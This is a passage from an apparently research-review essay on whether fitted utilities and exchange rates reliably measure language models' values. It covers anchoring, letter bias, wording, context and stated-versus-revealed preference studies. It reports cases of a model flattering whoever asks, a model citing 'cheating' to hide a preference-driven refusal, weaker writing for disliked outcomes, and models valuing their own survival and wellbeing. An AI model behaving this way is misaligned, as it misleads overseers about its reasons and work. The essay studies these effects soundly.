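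In one check, the researchers converted the prices to US dollars, which made the numbers about an eighth as large. Most of the estimated values stayed similar after being converted back. This counts against the idea that the estimates simply follow the size of the numbers offered.

### How anchoring could enter a forced choice

Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in a separate prompt, so starting-point bias couldn't carry over from one question to the next. But the numbers in each prompt can still affect the answer.

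Consider a choice between saving Nᵢ people in country I and Nⱼ people in country J. Suppose each number pulls the model's impression of the other, so that it treats ln Nᵢ as (1 − γ) ln Nᵢ + γ ln Nⱼ, and does the reverse for Nⱼ. If both countries' utility curves have slope a, the difference in utility becomes

a(1 − 2γ)(ln Nᵢ − ln Nⱼ) + bᵢ − bⱼ.

The pull makes the slope shallower but leaves the gap between the countries unchanged. If the slope a and the gap are both 0.5, the exchange rate without anchoring is exp(0.5/0.5), or 2.7 to 1. A moderate pull, with γ at 0.2, lowers the effective slope to 0.3 and raises the rate to exp(0.5/0.3), or 5.3 to 1, which is about double. You couldn't detect this from the ranking or the fit, because the countries keep their order and the curves fit as well as before. We don't yet know whether models respond to pairs of quantities in this way.

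When evaluators convert utilities into dollars, the amounts they offer also affect the result, because they affect the estimated slope of the money curve. Suppose evaluators fit a logarithmic curve to gifts of up to $1 million, and another outcome has a utility one unit above that of the largest gift. If the slope is 0.25, the outcome is worth exp(1/0.25) times $1 million, or about $55 million. If the slope is 0.2, it is worth about $148 million. Both values are far above any amount offered to the model.

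### Refitting on a different range

In surveys, the choice of amounts matters even without anchoring. *Referendum contingent valuation estimates* showed that chance differences in who receives which amount can alter the result. Hanemann and Krosnick re-estimated average willingness to pay from a survey about DDT and PCB contamination, using only some of the amounts. The average was $63 with all the amounts, $54 with only $140 and $215, and $13 with only $10 and $25. Votes at $10 and $25 can't show how many people would pay $100, so a cautious calculation from those votes gives a low average.

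Evaluators could run a similar test on exchange rates by fitting one set of curves to choices involving 1 to 100 lives and another to choices involving 100 to 10,000, then comparing the rates at 100 lives, where the ranges meet. If the gap between two countries is 0.5 in both fits, but the slope falls from 0.5 in the lower range to 0.25 in the upper one, the exchange rate rises from 2.7:1 to 7.4:1.

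A difference like this would show that the rate depends on the range, but not why. Each prompt leaves out the other quantities the evaluator is asking about, so the range as a whole can't anchor the model. Either the true curve isn't logarithmic, or the numbers within each prompt affect one another. Adding an irrelevant number to the prompt, as Owusu and colleagues did with the slot machine, would help detect anchoring directly.

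The hotel study came close to a range test when it drew a second set of 240 pairs, but the new pairs used the same five prices. Gemini's values changed little between the two sets, and Llama's changed most. Mazeika and colleagues' stability checks also left the quantities unchanged. Neither study therefore shows whether a different range of prices or quantities would change its values.

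## Do wording, answer options and context change the weights?

Besides setting the quantities in a prompt, an evaluator has to decide which outcome to list first, whether the model may answer that it has no preference, how to lay out the text, and whether to ask the question alone or as part of a larger task. If these decisions change only the presentation, they should have little effect on the answers of a model with settled values.

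### Models that always pick "A"

Mazeika and colleagues found that models sometimes choose the same letter whichever outcome it labels. Larger models do this less often, but GPT-4o still leaned towards "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B" in comparisons where they had no clear preference between the outcomes.

The team argues that this is how a model expresses indifference when the prompt offers no way to say so. In their example, GPT-4o chose between a car and a sum of money, and the letter determined its answer only when the two were close in value. It took the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both orders when the sum was $1,000. At $3,000, it picked "A" in both orders, so it took whichever option came first.

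Pooling the answers from both option orders turns "always A" into an even split. Across a wide range of models, utilities fitted to the pooled answers predicted held-out choices markedly better than utilities fitted without pooling. This is good evidence that favoring a letter doesn't reflect a preference about the outcomes. It is weaker evidence that the model is indifferent between them, because pooling would also improve the fit if the model were confused by the question or had no view about how the outcomes compare.

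Small changes in the sum could distinguish between these explanations. If GPT-4o is indifferent between the car and $3,000, an offer of $3,500 should make it choose the money. If it instead keeps picking "A" for every sum from $2,000 to $6,000, it can't be indifferent between the car and all of these sums, since it surely prefers $6,000 to $2,000. Such a wide band of "A" answers would mean that the model has no precise exchange rate between cars and money. The published example can't show how wide the band is, because it jumps from $1,000 to $3,000 to $10,000.

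Some models choose by position so often that indifference is unlikely to explain it. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of models that book on a user's behalf, called these models "locked" and found no usable preferences in any of them, even when the researchers sampled their answers. In longer lists, the locked model Llama 3.1 8B still chose the first option 61 per cent of the time, compared with 2 to 10 per cent for models that responded to the options' content.

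The order of answer options can also change a study's conclusions. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), researchers trained models on different mixtures of opinion texts and measured how the models' agreement scores changed. Reversing the answer options usually reversed the direction of the change. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025) reports that reordering multiple-choice options substantially changed the answers of all six models tested, while paraphrasing the prompt mostly had no effect. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) cites evidence that the order of scenarios also shifts human moral judgments, and describes presenting both orders as standard practice.

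### What averaging both orders repairs

Suppose that a model's utility for x exceeds its utility for y by d, measured in units of noise, and that the letter "A" adds a fixed pull c to whichever outcome it labels. The model then picks x with probability Φ(d + c) when x is option A, and Φ(d − c) when x is option B. Pooling the two orders gives

P = [Φ(d + c) + Φ(d − c)]/2.

P is exactly one half when d is zero, however strong the pull, and above one half when d is positive. Averaging therefore recovers which outcome the model prefers and where it is indifferent, but not how much it prefers one outcome. The next table shows what happens when c is 2.

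| True gap d | Share choosing x without a pull | Pooled share with a pull of 2 | Gap inferred from the pooled share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69% | 53% | 0.08 |
| 1 | 84% | 58% | 0.20 |
| 2 | 98% | 75% | 0.67 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 92% | 1.41 |

Pooling keeps the gaps in the same order but shrinks small gaps by a much larger proportion than large ones. A gap of 3 is six times a gap of 0.5, but after pooling it appears about 18 times as large. Evaluators can avoid this problem by searching directly for the numbers of lives at which a model is indifferent, but may not avoid it if they read the rate off fitted curves, because the slope and the gap between countries can shrink by different proportions. Fitting the pull as a separate term, instead of averaging it away, would also avoid the distortion if the pull is the same for every pair.

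A mild order bias may have little effect on the estimated weights. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* swapped the two hotel rooms in every question and obtained similar coefficients, although all three models showed some position bias.

### Stating what each choice costs

Averaging over both orders can't remove the effect of wording that is the same in each. In Mazeika and colleagues' prompt, each option describes one group of people being saved, and the model has to infer what happens to the other group. In an online discussion of the first version of their paper, one commenter reran the exchange-rate experiment with the published code to test whether this mattered.

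A typical question in the original asks whether the model prefers that 600 Christians or 500 Muslims are saved from terminal illness. The commenter's version also states who dies under each option, so either 600 Christians are saved and 500 Muslims die, or 500 Muslims are saved and 600 Christians die. With this wording, GPT-4o's rates moved much closer to one to one.

| Exchange rate | Original wording | Cost stated |
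|---|---|---|
| American lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Japanese lives per Nigerian life | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |
| Atheist lives per Muslim life | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The commenter got 6.2 with the original wording, for which the paper reports about 10. Most of the difference in weight disappeared with the new wording, but the groups stayed in the same order, with Nigerian lives above Japanese and Japanese above American, and Muslim lives above atheist and atheist above Christian. The commenter wasn't sure that 1.4 could be distinguished from 1, given the noise in the experiment.

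Mentioning deaths shouldn't have this effect on a model that simply weighs lives. If the model counts each death as a loss equal to the gain from the matching rescue, the reworded question doubles the difference between the two options without moving the point at which that difference is zero. Yet the logarithm of the rate (the gap between the countries divided by the slope) fell by about 70 per cent, from ln 6.2 to ln 1.7. Either GPT-4o's leaning towards Japan weakened or its answers became more sensitive to the numbers, and the rerun doesn't show which.

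Mazeika replied that the team had meant the model to compare the states of the world implied by hearing each of two news reports, against an assumed baseline. Saying that one group lives and the other dies implies different states of the world, so the utilities needn't match. Mazeika added that the size of the utilities had barely changed when the team described the people as ones "who would otherwise die".

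The commenter answered that a preference between two pieces of news isn't a valuation of lives. Suppose someone in Nigeria has been saved from malaria. This is mostly good news, since the disease is common there. The same news from the United States would also mean that an American had caught malaria, which is rare and might point to an outbreak. A respondent could reasonably prefer the news from Nigeria while valuing both people equally.

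Mazeika thought this didn't apply, because terminal illness occurs everywhere, and also thought the prompt made it fairly clear that only one group would be saved. The commenter then asked why spelling that out had reduced the rates so much if it was already clear to the model.

That question is hard to answer in the team's favor. If the prompt is about news, the rates don't measure the value of lives. If it is about who should live, the new wording describes the same choice and the rates should not have changed. But the rerun tested only one alternative wording, on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, so 1.7 is not necessarily the true rate, and another reasonable wording could produce a third figure.

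One exchange about GPT-4o-mini shows how option order and wording can together affect a model's choices. A commenter asked the model to choose between saving one Muslim from terminal illness (option A) and receiving $30 (option B). It chose the money 68 per cent of the time in this order, but saved the person almost every time when the order was reversed. Averaging the two orders would give a preference of about 66 per cent for saving the person. When the prompt stated that the person would die if the model took the money, it saved the person more than 99.9 per cent of the time in either order. Mazeika couldn't reproduce the initial result and found that the model nearly always saved the person. The commenter then repeated the identical prompt and got a majority for the money on some occasions and about 90 per cent for the person on others.

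The words used to refer to the model can also change the weights. GPT-4o-mini valued years of healthy life most for "you", less for "You (an AI assistant based on the GPT-4 architecture)", and least for an AI assistant described in the third person. This complicates the claim that GPT-4o ranks its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, because a model may not take "you" to mean an AI.

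### Letting the model answer "no preference"

A forced choice also rules out the answer that two lives are worth the same. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested GPT-4o with and without that option. They used the 11 countries from the original exchange-rate analysis, compared every pair in both directions, and repeated each comparison three times. One version used a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, while the other used a four-point scale with no midpoint, which forced the model to favour one country.

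On the five-point scale, GPT-4o chose "No preference" in every comparison, so all 11 countries received the same score. On the four-point scale, it favoured some countries over others, as it had in the original study. Khan and colleagues conclude that forcing a choice creates the preference it appears to reveal.

The result counts heavily against a literal reading of the exchange rate. A respondent who really valued one Japanese life as much as ten American lives would not be neutral between one Japanese life and one American life. But GPT-4o may still have a weak leaning that it uses only to break ties, so the experiment doesn't show that the hierarchy is an illusion. If its fitted curves have a slope of 0.25 and the combined noise is 1, even a rate of 10 to 1 requires a utility gap of only 0.58. The model would then favour the Japanese life 72 per cent of the time in a forced choice, and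 might well report no preference if given that option.

It is also possible that GPT-4o has a stronger leaning that the acceptable answer conceals. Mazeika and colleagues had warned that this could happen if the model was asked directly.

To help distinguish these cases, an evaluator could keep the neutral option but offer unequal numbers, such as ten lives in one country against one in another. A model that values everyone equally should pick the ten, whichever country they are in. If it still answers "No preference", it is declining to compare people rather than valuing them equally. If it saves ten Japanese people over one American but is neutral about ten Americans and one Japanese person, it weights the two nationalities very differently even with the neutral option available.

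Neutral answers are common in other models. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" when they stated their preferences, and between 48 and 100 per cent of their answers were one of the two. "Equal Preference" means that two options are worth the same, while "Depends" means only that the question leaves out something important. A forced-choice study would record both as an even split, or as a preference if a slight leaning decided the answer.

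Khan and colleagues also tested five leading models of the time on 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the answer scale, or had the model reply with the text of an answer instead of its number. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between countries. In another experiment, models compared cover letters rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking for a rationale before the rating changed the results significantly on three of six cultural dimensions.

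### Blank lines and invisible characters

An invisible character in a survey question can affect a language model's answer but not a human respondent's. The latest version of *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (Mohammadi, 2024) tests this on four recent open-weight models. In its main example, the model chooses between a $200 flight that takes five hours and a $350 flight that takes two. Mohammadi reads the probability of each answer directly from the model, so none of the differences come from random sampling.

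Adding four invisible spaces after the question raised Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 44 to 53 per cent, making that its more likely answer. Adding five blank lines lowered Gemma 4 12B's probability from 92 to 59 per cent. Repeating a prompt can't reveal this kind of sensitivity, because every repetition contains the same characters.

Mohammadi compared ten small layout edits, such as replacing "Flight" with "Option" or a comma with a semicolon, with a $150 change in the price of one flight, which should matter. Because the effect of each edit depends on which others are present, Mohammadi divided the total effect using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages what each change contributes over every possible order of the changes.

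A simplified example of the rule has two changes, the price increase and all ten edits treated as one. In Muse Glimmer, raising the price lowered the log-odds of choosing the first flight by 3.25 with the original wording and by 2.50 after the edits. The price's Shapley value is the average of these two effects, a fall of about 2.9.

In the full analysis, the ten edits together received more credit than the price change on half of the 16 flight questions for Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8 27B. For the two Gemma models, the price change received more credit than the edits on three quarters of the questions.

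The drop in the weight on price from 3.25 to 2.50 affects estimates of willingness to pay, which are calculated by dividing another attribute's weight by the weight on price. If the weight on travel time stayed the same, rewording the question alone would raise the estimated value of a faster flight by 30 per cent.

Even the direction of a framing effect depended on the rest of the question's wording. Mohammadi inserted "only" before the $200 price in 1,024 versions of the question. The word made Muse Glimmer more likely to choose the cheaper flight in 347 versions, less likely in 429, and made no difference in 248. A researcher who tested one version could have reported any of these three results.

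These effects are largest when the choice is close. On ten of the 16 flight questions, one flight was better in some respect and no worse in any other, and every model gave that flight a probability above 90 per cent. This helps reconcile the findings with Mazeika and colleagues' robustness checks, in which changes to spacing and punctuation left the broad ranking almost intact. Most pairs in a list that runs from gifts of money to global catastrophe aren't close, but comparisons between equal numbers of lives in two countries may be close.

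### The same choice inside five tasks

Models usually make choices in the middle of a task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether the task changes the preferences models express. They put the same forced choices into prompts about writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog, and compared the answers with those to a plain question. They added one line before the choice to name the task and one line after it telling the model to reason within that task. The five models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Mistral Small 4, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Llama, could write a few hundred words of reasoning before answering.

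One experiment had the models compare 15 countries on six traits, including which has "better vibes" and which has a higher life expectancy. For each model and trait, the researchers compared the choices between every pair of contexts and found a significant difference in 37 per cent of cases. The rate for Llama 3.3 70B was also 37 per cent, but it was only 10 per cent when they paraphrased the prompts instead of changing the context, and 5 per cent when they changed the temperature. Every model favoured the Global North more in the plain version than it did on average across contexts, so the plain version was not a neutral midpoint.

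The second experiment is a smaller version of the original utility study. Trhlik and colleagues wrote 50 outcomes and had the models compare all 1,225 pairs in both orders, ten times each, in every context. They fitted Thurstonian utilities separately for each context. The average rank correlation between contexts was 0.96, but 60.8 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts.

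The ranking was less stable within some categories than across the whole list. The table gives rank correlations averaged over the five models.

| Outcomes | Average across pairs of contexts | Least similar pair of contexts |
|---|---|---|
| World events | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Resources and powers for AI | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Money | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| The model's own survival and values | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Animals | 0.92 | 0.83 |
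| Human life in seven regions | 0.88 | 0.71 |

Human life, the category behind the best-known exchange rates, came last. Some of the instability must come from how closely these outcomes are ranked, since a small shift can reorder near-equals but can't move a nuclear war above a cure for Alzheimer's disease. The changes could still matter. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a school essay, for six of the seven regions it ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death there. It did so for two regions in the video blog and for none in the other three contexts.

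### Two different exchange rates

Trhlik and colleagues also report that exchange rates varied by a factor of 2.47 across five contexts. They calculated each exchange rate by setting the utility of "no change" to zero and dividing one outcome's utility by another's. For each pair of outcomes, they then divided the largest of the five rates by the smallest. The median result was 1.69 for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the medians for the five models averaged 2.47. A typical shift between two contexts was smaller, a factor of 1.55.

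These ratios differ from rates read off logarithmic curves. A ratio compares the benefit of saving one person in each country, while the curves estimate how many people in one country the model would have to save to match saving one in the other. Suppose preventing a death has a utility of 1.2 in country J and 1.0 in country I. The ratio is 1.2, but if both countries' curves have a slope of 0.25, the log-curve rate is exp(0.2/0.25), or about 2.2 lives in I for one in J.

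The ratios also depend on where zero lies. "No change" is a sensible zero, but any shift in how a model judges it affects every ratio. If two outcomes have utilities of 2 and 1, their ratio is 2. If a new context then raises only "no change", by 0.5, resetting it to zero lowers the other two utilities to 1.5 and 0.5. The ratio is now 3, although the model's preference between the two outcomes has not changed. This shift would not affect a log-curve rate, which uses only the gap between outcomes.

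Random error also inflates the comparison. If each ratio had an error of about 20 per cent, the largest of five would typically be about 1.6 times the smallest even if context had no effect. The 2.47 figure is therefore best read as a rough sign that ratios are unstable, not as an estimate of how far a rate between two countries would move.

### Why a high correlation doesn't protect the rates

A correlation of 0.96 sounds like strong evidence of stability, and for the broad ranking it is. For a particular group of similar outcomes, it is very little evidence. Imagine a list of 50 outcomes in which saving a life in each of seven regions takes seven neighbouring places. Now reverse the order of the regions and leave the other 43 outcomes where they were. The rank correlation is

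ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/[n(n² − 1)],

where n is the number of outcomes and d is the change in each outcome's rank. The regions move by 6, 4, 2, 0, 2, 4 and 6 places, so Σd² is 112, and ρ is 1 − 672/124,950, or 0.995. The model has completely reversed its ranking of the regions, and the correlation is almost perfect.

The sizes of the gaps are even less secure. Suppose that the 50 utilities have a standard deviation of s, and that a new context adds an independent random shift with standard deviation e to each of them. The ordinary correlation between the two sets is

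ρ = s/√(s² + e²).

The gap between two countries then shifts by about √2 × e, and a rate from a log curve with slope a changes by a factor of exp(√2 × e/a). If s is 1.5, which roughly suits utilities that mostly lie between −3 and 3, the typical changes are as follows.

| Correlation | Shift in the gap | Change in the rate if a = 0.5 | Change in the rate if a = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.09 | 1.2 times | 1.5 times |
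| 0.99 | 0.30 | 1.8 times | 3.4 times |
| 0.96 | 0.62 | 3.4 times | 12 times |

A rate could therefore move from 2:1 to nearly 7:1 while the correlation stayed at 0.99. The calculation assumes that every outcome shifts independently and by a similar amount. A context that equally increased the weight a model gives to all lives would leave the rates between countries unchanged. But nobody can tell from the correlation whether this happened, so an evaluator who wants to show that a rate is stable has to measure the rate itself in each context.

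### A changed context or a changed question?

Defenders of fitted utilities can reply that some of these experiments changed the question. People's choices depend on context too, often for good reasons. Someone who would not smuggle medicine for a stranger might do it for their own child, and this difference would not show that the person has no values.

In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) took dilemmas in which the model could break a moral rule, such as the rule against killing, and rewrote them in three ways. One version spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, another described the victims' suffering vividly, and a third replaced strangers with family or friends. Nearly all of the 22 models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. In a survey of 132 people, the same changes raised willingness by 8,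 11 and 12 points respectively.

The reply works well for the family version, where the relationship gives the respondent a new reason to act. It works less well for vivid descriptions, which add feeling but don't change the outcomes. People also respond to vivid descriptions, which makes the models' behaviour more human but doesn't make the resulting weights more trustworthy.

The contexts that Trhlik and colleagues used fall somewhere in between. Writing a Reddit post doesn't change how bad a death is, but it may change what the model is trying to do. A video blog is written in the user's voice, so a model might choose the option that such a person would defend on camera. That would be closer to imitation than to stating its own values. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a shift in preferences from a shift in what the model thinks the user expects.

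If imitation explains the results, a model could still have one stable set of values that it expresses only when asked directly. But those values would be of little use to evaluators, who measure utilities mainly to predict what models will do when people use them for news articles, essays and other work. Mazeika accepted in the online discussion that a model has no single utility function, and suggested that the goodness it assigns to an outcome depends on how much computation it can spend on the question. On that view, a reported rate should come with a description of the conditions under which it was measured.

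Context can matter even when the task and the outcomes stay fixed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, cited by Trhlik and colleagues, reports that the model's preferences about its own treatment varied with how the question was framed. Claude models chose between a change Mythos Preview had suggested for its own circumstances, such as input into its training, and a minor act of helpfulness, such as saving a user several hours. The table shows how often they chose the change.

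| Model | Plain question | Question from "the Anthropic model welfare team" | Note that training may make models undervalue their welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59% | 83% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 80% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 45% | 57% |

One passage of the card swaps the last two figures for Mythos Preview. The version in the table matches Anthropic's main result, and only that version fits Anthropic's statement that the models ranked in the same order under every framing.

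Although the ranking of models was stable, preferences within a model could reverse. Opus 4.6 slightly favoured the helpful act when the question named no asker, but clearly favoured the change when the welfare team asked. Mythos Preview favoured the change both times, but its preference rose from 59 to 83 per cent. In a Thurstonian model with constant noise, that rise means the utility gap grew about fourfold, from 0.23 to 0.95.

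Ordinary rewording had much less effect. Anthropic asked each question 30 times with different wordings and orders, and Mythos Preview departed from its majority answer only 8 per cent of the time. Its ranking of 3,600 possible tasks was also fairly stable. Most rewordings, including one that asked which task it would enjoy more, produced rankings that correlated with the original at between 0.73 and 0.89. The correlation fell to 0.48 when the question asked which task was most helpful, which is reassuring because that is a different question.

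The identity of the asker is harder to classify. A model might take a welfare team's question more seriously because the team may be able to act on the answer, just as a survey respondent might if they believed their vote counted. The model could also be telling the team what the team seems to want to hear. Evaluators could separate these explanations by attributing the question to a team with equal power to act but the opposite interest, such as one responsible for making the model more useful to customers. If the model is flattering whoever asks, its answers should then move the other way.

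## Do stated values predict what models do?

Survey respondents usually give up nothing whichever way they answer, so they can easily promise money they would never hand over. Economists have measured how much this matters by making some of the offers real. This is harder to measure in language models, which have no money to hand over.

### Saying and paying

Hypothetical bias is the gap between what people say they would pay and what they pay when the payment is real. In a typical experiment, one group says what it would pay for something, and another group has to pay. If the first group offers $30 on average and the second pays $15, the ratio of hypothetical to real payment is 2.

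List and Gallet (2001), in *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?*, analysed 29 experimental studies and found that people overstated their values by a factor of about three on average. James Murphy and colleagues analysed 28 studies in 2005 and found that the ratio of stated to actual values averaged 2.6 but had a median of only 1.35. A few extreme results can raise the average this far above the median. If four studies found ratios of 1, 1.2, 1.35 and 1.5 and a fifth found 8, the average would be 2.6 and the median 1.35. Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding Hypothetical Bias*, analysed 131 studies and found that people said they would spend about twice as much, on average, as they did.

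Exaggeration distorts the ratio between the values of two goods unless people exaggerate both by the same factor. List and Gallet found that people exaggerate the value of private goods less than that of public ones. If people state 1.5 times the true value of a private good and three times the true value of a public one, the public good will appear to be worth twice as much as a private good of equal value.

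Penn and Hu found that three survey methods narrow the gap. Researchers can warn respondents that people tend to exaggerate, ask them how sure they are and discount the uncertain answers, or tell them that their answers may have consequences.

### When a vote rewards the truth

Carson and Theodore Groves explained in 2007 why consequences should matter. Suppose a policy would cost a household t. It passes with probability p₁ if the household votes yes and p₀ if the household votes no. In the notation used earlier for willingness to pay (WTP), the household's expected gain from voting yes rather than no is

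(p₁ − p₀) × [v(q₁, y − t) − v(q₀, y)].

The term in square brackets is the change in utility if the policy passes and the household pays. As long as p₁ is larger than p₀, even by one in a million, the household does best by voting yes when its WTP is above t and no when it is below. If the two probabilities are equal, the vote makes no difference to the household, so economic theory can't predict how it will vote.

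The argument requires a compulsory payment and only two options. With three options, a respondent may vote for their second choice to keep out the one they like least. With voluntary payments, someone who says they would give $50 to a seabird fund makes the fund more likely to exist, at no cost to themselves, and can then leave the giving to others. Their survey answer overstates what the birds are worth to them, and their real donation understates it. Part of the measured gap between stated and real donations therefore arises because real donations are lower than the value people place on the birds.

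In 2012, Christian Vossler, Maurice Doyon and Daniel Rondeau extended the theory to surveys that ask a series of yes-or-no questions. They also ran a field experiment in which some participants made binding decisions with real money and others made decisions with no direct financial consequences. The results suggested that people can answer truthfully without paying, provided they see more than a weak chance of influencing policy. Under the theory, any chance would be enough. People who believe a survey matters may also differ in other ways from those who don't, so the effect of the belief itself is hard to isolate.

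### A respondent that never pays

The forced choices that Mazeika and colleagues gave models don't meet these conditions. Nobody told the models that choosing an outcome would make it more likely, so p₁ and p₀ were equal. Alexander and Kling had models advise an imaginary household, which would have paid, so the models had nothing to lose.

The answers may still have been true. Carson and Groves's argument applies to respondents who have a preference and might gain by hiding it. A model with no money can't exaggerate in the hope that others will pay, so it lacks one common reason people have for exaggerating. But the referendum format doesn't ensure that a model will answer truthfully.

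Researchers could give a model's choice real consequences, for example by promising $10 to whichever of two charities it picks and then paying that charity. The model would have to treat the promise as genuine, and it still wouldn't pay anything itself. But a model can vary how well it does a task. If it prefers an outcome, it might perform better on tasks that lead to that outcome.

### Seven models and four writing tasks

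*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tested this idea with seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The researchers first had each model make forced choices about four kinds of outcome: saving people of various religions, saving people from various countries, saving animals, and adopting political policies. The utilities fitted to these choices predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 0.944.

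The models then wrote essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese into English. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For each comparison, a model wrote two entries for the same task, one to win an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and one to win an outcome from the bottom third.

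Three other models judged each pair of entries in both orders, without seeing the promised outcomes, and the majority decided the winner. If the measured preferences motivated the models that wrote the entries, the entry written for the preferred outcome should have won more than half the time.

It won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear advantage. The researchers made three further comparisons to test whether anything in a prompt could change the quality of the writing. All win rates in the table exclude ties.

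| Difference between the two prompts | Entry counted | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred or less preferred outcome | Preferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Instruction to make a great effort, or none | Great effort | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | World-class | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome, or none | Harmful outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

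Instructions to try harder worked in 25 of the 28 combinations. They made the incident reports about 66 words longer on average, whereas the preferred outcomes added fewer than two. The models could therefore write better than they did by default, and the judges could detect the improvement.

The judges picked a winner in only 3,865 of the 8,400 pairs that tested preferences. The rest were ties, so the result is less precise than it would be if every pair had a winner. The comparison could have missed a small effect, but not one close in size to the effect of asking for more effort.

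The researchers also checked whether the preferences had been too weak, but larger utility gaps did not reliably produce more wins. The tenth of pairs with the largest gaps had the highest win rate, 57.3 per cent. The researchers traced this to political policies, where models seemed to write worse essays for policies they disliked rather than better ones for policies they liked. Letting the models reason before writing made no difference.

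### Is a promised donation a fair test?

A model may not believe that a sponsor will save 1,000 people because of an essay. The researchers reply that models wrote worse when a similar competition offered harmful outcomes. This shows that the models took the promised outcome into account, but they may still not have believed the promise, since training to avoid helping with harmful projects could make a model respond to the words alone.

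A second difficulty is that most outcomes in the bottom third were also good. For DeepSeek V3.2, the highest-ranked religious outcome was saving 1,000 Christians, and the lowest was saving one Hindu. A writer who cared about people would try hard for either. But the models wrote no better for highly ranked outcomes than when nothing was at stake, so equal enthusiasm can't be the whole explanation.

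The example also shows that many comparisons set a large number of lives against a small one, so the experiment tested an ordinary preference for saving more people along with the troubling preferences between nationalities and religions. Neither kind of preference led to better writing for the preferred outcome. If a model almost always chooses 1,000 lives over one and still writes equally well for both, then the lack of extra effort for preferred countries is not a sign that those preferences are less real than its preference for saving more people.

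People can have preferences without letting them affect their work. A translator who cares more about pandas than opera may still translate as carefully for an opera charity as for a panda charity. Developers train models to do good work for whoever asks, which could have the same effect. The result is strong evidence against the view that fitted utilities are desires that make a model try harder. It is weaker evidence about what a model does when its task is to choose between outcomes or to advise somebody who has to choose.

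### Advice, refusals and performance

Models' stated preferences predict the advice they give. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested five unnamed leading models on 72 potential donation recipients. They had each model choose between every pair, and separately had it rank 36 of the recipients directly. The rankings implied by the pairwise choices had correlations of 0.91 to 0.92 with the direct rankings.

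In new prompts, a user asked which of two entities to donate to. The ranking implied by the model's advice had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.98 with its own stated preferences. When the user asked how to divide $100,000 among 36 entities, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91. A model's stated preferences therefore predicted its advice, even without any instruction to use them.

This is good evidence about rankings, but the advice question closely resembles the preference question. A model that scored entities by their reputation could give the same answers to both. The prompt also described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged models to use their own preferences. Slama and colleagues report rank correlations, which don't show whether a model that strongly prefers one entity also recommends giving it proportionally more.

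Refusals resemble stated preferences less than donation choices do. Slama and colleagues repeated each pairwise donation question up to 100 times until the model gave a usable answer, and counted the attempts. All five models refused more often when the question involved entities they ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. Preferences may not have caused the refusals, because a controversial organisation might both rank low and make a model reluctant to recommend anything.

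The results were mixed when models had to perform a task. The models answered yes-or-no questions about short passages, and each prompt said that correct answers would win the user money to donate to a particular entity. Two models were more accurate when the money would go to entities they preferred, one showed some evidence of the opposite, and two showed no relationship. In the model with the strongest relationship, accuracy rose only from 88.9 per cent for the least preferred entities to 89.5 per cent for the most preferred.

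One of the models also refused these reading questions more often when the prize would go to an entity it ranked low. In those cases, it was more likely to explain that helping would be cheating, although every prompt described the same competition. An evaluator who relied on the model's explanation would have missed the preference.

On harder tasks that required web searches or hacking skills, preferences made no significant difference. Slama and colleagues warn that they had too little data to detect small effects. Accuracy may also be a poor measure of motivation. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* used writing tasks partly because even strongly urging models to try harder had not raised their scores on standard tests of science, mathematics and coding. A donation probably wouldn't raise them either.

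### What counts as a revealed preference

Economists usually reserve the term "revealed preference" for choices with real consequences. Researchers who study language models use it more loosely, and their results depend on which choices they count as revealed preferences.

*Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) defines a stated preference as a model's answer about a general principle, and a revealed preference as its forced choice in a specific scenario. The rate at which models followed each principle differed between the two settings by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The study excluded Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it gave neutral answers to most of the general questions.

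Some of these differences aren't contradictions. GPT-4.1 agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and chose to make a car swerve into one person to spare five. It refused to swerve into two people, but the general question was only about sacrificing one. GPT-4.1 also said that people care more about looks than money in a partner. It then chose the more attractive partner when told "You are Peter" and the richer one when told "You are Kate". The first answer describes people in general and the other two imitate characters, so none of them reveals the model's own preferences.

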